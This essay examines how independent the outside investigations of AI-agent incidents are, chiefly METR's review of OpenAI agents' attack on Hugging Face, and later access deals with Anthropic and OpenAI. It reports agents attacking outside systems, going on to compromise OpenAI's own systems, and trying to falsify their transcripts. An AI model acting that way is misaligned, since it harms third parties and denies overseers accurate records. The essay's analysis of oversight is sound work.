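An outside review's independence depends on who sets the questions, chooses the evidence, pays, edits the report and controls future access. OpenAI had at least some control over each of these when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

METR published its view of how serious incidents should be investigated the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks independent researchers should lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. They should establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed, then trace the behaviour to its causes in training. To do this, they would need to run the models involved and analyse training data.

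The July 29 agreement covered much of the first part and none of the second. METR and OpenAI settled on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is reasonable because many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, but its answer is also the most likely to serve as an excuse.

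The investigators could not look into how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem and everything after July 13 were also out of scope, although OpenAI has said that agents went on compromising its own systems after that date.

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data. For the first two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that didn't break in themselves but helped plan the attack or shared ways to cheat. After METR noted that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets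 overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

The original plan was for two days on site, but METR spent six there over three visits. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report after each return visit. If it had been required to publish after the first visit, its report would have been based on a much less complete set of transcripts.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators therefore relied on OpenAI even for the model that did most of the reading.

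OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

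The most serious limit was that METR could not run the research model behind nearly all of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not replay the runs with different instructions or evidence, which Anthropic had done before revising its verdict on Mythos 5. METR could describe the reasons the agents gave for joining the attack, but not test whether those reasons explained what they did.

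Critics objected to calling this investigation independent. They argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside review while keeping the power to narrow the questions, cut the text and decide whether to invite the same investigators again. Some praised the investigators' work but criticised the terms they worked under.

METR partly concedes the point about future access. It writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of its choices in drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. It also says OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and data.

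The published findings partly support this defence. METR's account of the attack, including the agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts, is unflattering to OpenAI. Concern for the relationship is more likely to have softened the wording than to have removed a major finding. The narrow scope is a bigger problem, because a reader might take METR's silence about OpenAI's safeguards as approval when METR had no permission to assess them.

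### What the later agreements changed

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. The two can extend the initial eight-week term, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic had also mentioned letting METR run the relevant models. If METR can run them, it can repeat Anthropic's replays and try its own.

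AISI also plans to have METR review its incident. AISI doesn't sell models, but it still has a reputation to protect, and The Decoder notes that METR already works with AISI. METR, a small organisation, will then have reviewed all three sets of incidents, so a problem that its methods miss could go unnoticed in every review.

METR appears to have published no findings from either review by early December 2026. Its widely covered November report on Anthropic is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the work on the incidents.

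Meanwhile, reviewers and developers were negotiating over who controls publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On October 15, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports, and they can publish without prior approval.

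OpenAI followed on November 16, making agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models could covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of reviewers but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Under its terms, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

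The table compares these arrangements with two other METR reviews from autumn 2026.

| Review | What the reviewer can see | What the company can do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI, and interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| METR on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report, October | Only the internal version of the risk report | Veto the review or redact any part |
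| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR may disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
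| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and interviews | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

A company's formal powers don't reliably predict how much it will redact. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it made no redactions. It had less power over the November study, yet it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

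Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. This may be right, but the public now has to rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

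Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks outside judgment alone is not enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims clear enough for an auditor to verify. An auditor's approval would then be one more opinion, so the evidence itself should be public. This objection has less force for a probe with a good rule sheet. An outsider can tell from the records whether an email left the copy, and two outsiders should get the same answer.

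Under all of these agreements, the company can still choose its reviewer, the arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat to under-report pollution. Unlike those auditors, METR is funded by donations and takes no fee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that cannot work without a company's data still depends on that company, even if its funding comes from elsewhere.

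Some evidence suggests that METR can criticise a company and keep its access. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. A reviewer might still withhold a harsher finding without the public knowing.

### Agreeing with the verdict but not the reasons

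An outside judge can be useful even when it agrees with the company's conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The three METR researchers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

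How long the verdict will hold depends on why the risk is low. A more capable model may still be safe if good safeguards keep the risk low, but if the risk is low only because the current model lacks some ability, the verdict may be out of date at the next release. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Suppose the purchasing agent's email had reached the supplier during a holiday, and somebody had cancelled the order before the warehouse reopened. An internal judge might record minor harm and conclude that the copy was safe to reuse. An outside judge might agree that the harm was minor but point out that only the holiday had prevented a shipment. The company would then disconnect the mail server before the next probe.

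METR had a similar result in a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also thought the public risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL. METR could judge this because it had seen the private version and other internal data.

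### When an outside judge is worth the cost

An outside review is worth its cost C if

q × L > C,

where q is the probability that the review corrects a wrong verdict and L is the loss from leaving the verdict wrong. Suppose an outside firm would charge the purchasing company 10,000 euros. The shipment was worth 5,200 euros, so the review would not pay for itself even if it were certain to correct a mistake. The company does better to let its auditor call the supplier.

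The auditor can use the supplier as a kind of outside judge, at no charge, by sending it the harm verdict and asking whether it agrees. The supplier has no reason to protect the purchasing company, and if it spent a day repacking goods, it will object to a verdict of "none".

L becomes 2.08 million euros if the company sells its agent, together with the software for making test copies, to 400 other firms and the same fault costs each of them 5,200 euros. A review with only a 2% chance of correcting a wrong verdict would then be worth 41,600 euros. The company would also have a stronger reason to call the fault a one-off, which would make its own verdict less reliable.

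An outside judge is also worthwhile when the people harmed cannot check the company's account, or when senior managers would have to approve a verdict against their own decisions. It adds little when the evidence is simple and anyone affected can see it, or when the company has already admitted the harm and the only question left is how to repair the fault.

If a company wants an outside review, it should agree on the terms before anything goes wrong. The reviewer should be able to add questions, request evidence the company did not offer and disclose any refusal. The company can have a fixed period to request redactions of real secrets, but it should not edit the conclusions. Paying in advance, or through an industry fund, would make the fee independent of the verdict. A contract for several years would make the reviewer less afraid of losing access after one harsh report.

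### Whether the law should require outside investigation

A company that decides for itself tends to count only its own losses in L. The security firms that installed Mythos 5's package and the maintainer of the GitHub project suffered losses that no developer had to count. Voluntary reviews will therefore be too rare, and developers may avoid them after the incidents where a review would be most damaging.

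METR proposes that companies log incidents and accept independent investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says that companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both approaches rely on the company's cooperation. Some critics of the OpenAI investigation want legislation requiring developers to admit investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity. They compare this to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents without needing an airline's invitation.

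A legal duty would free investigators from worrying about future access, because a developer could not shut them out over a harsh report. But employees may speak less freely to an official investigator than to METR if their answers could lead to a penalty, and a company might avoid looking for incidents that it would then have to report. A government agency would also have to hire or train people who can investigate an incident as complex as the attack on Hugging Face.

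The law would need a threshold that is easy to apply. It could require an outside investigation whenever an agent attacks the system of an organisation that has not agreed to take part. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would all qualify, including the failed attack on the GitHub project. The company could leave the purchasing probe, which would not qualify, to its auditor.
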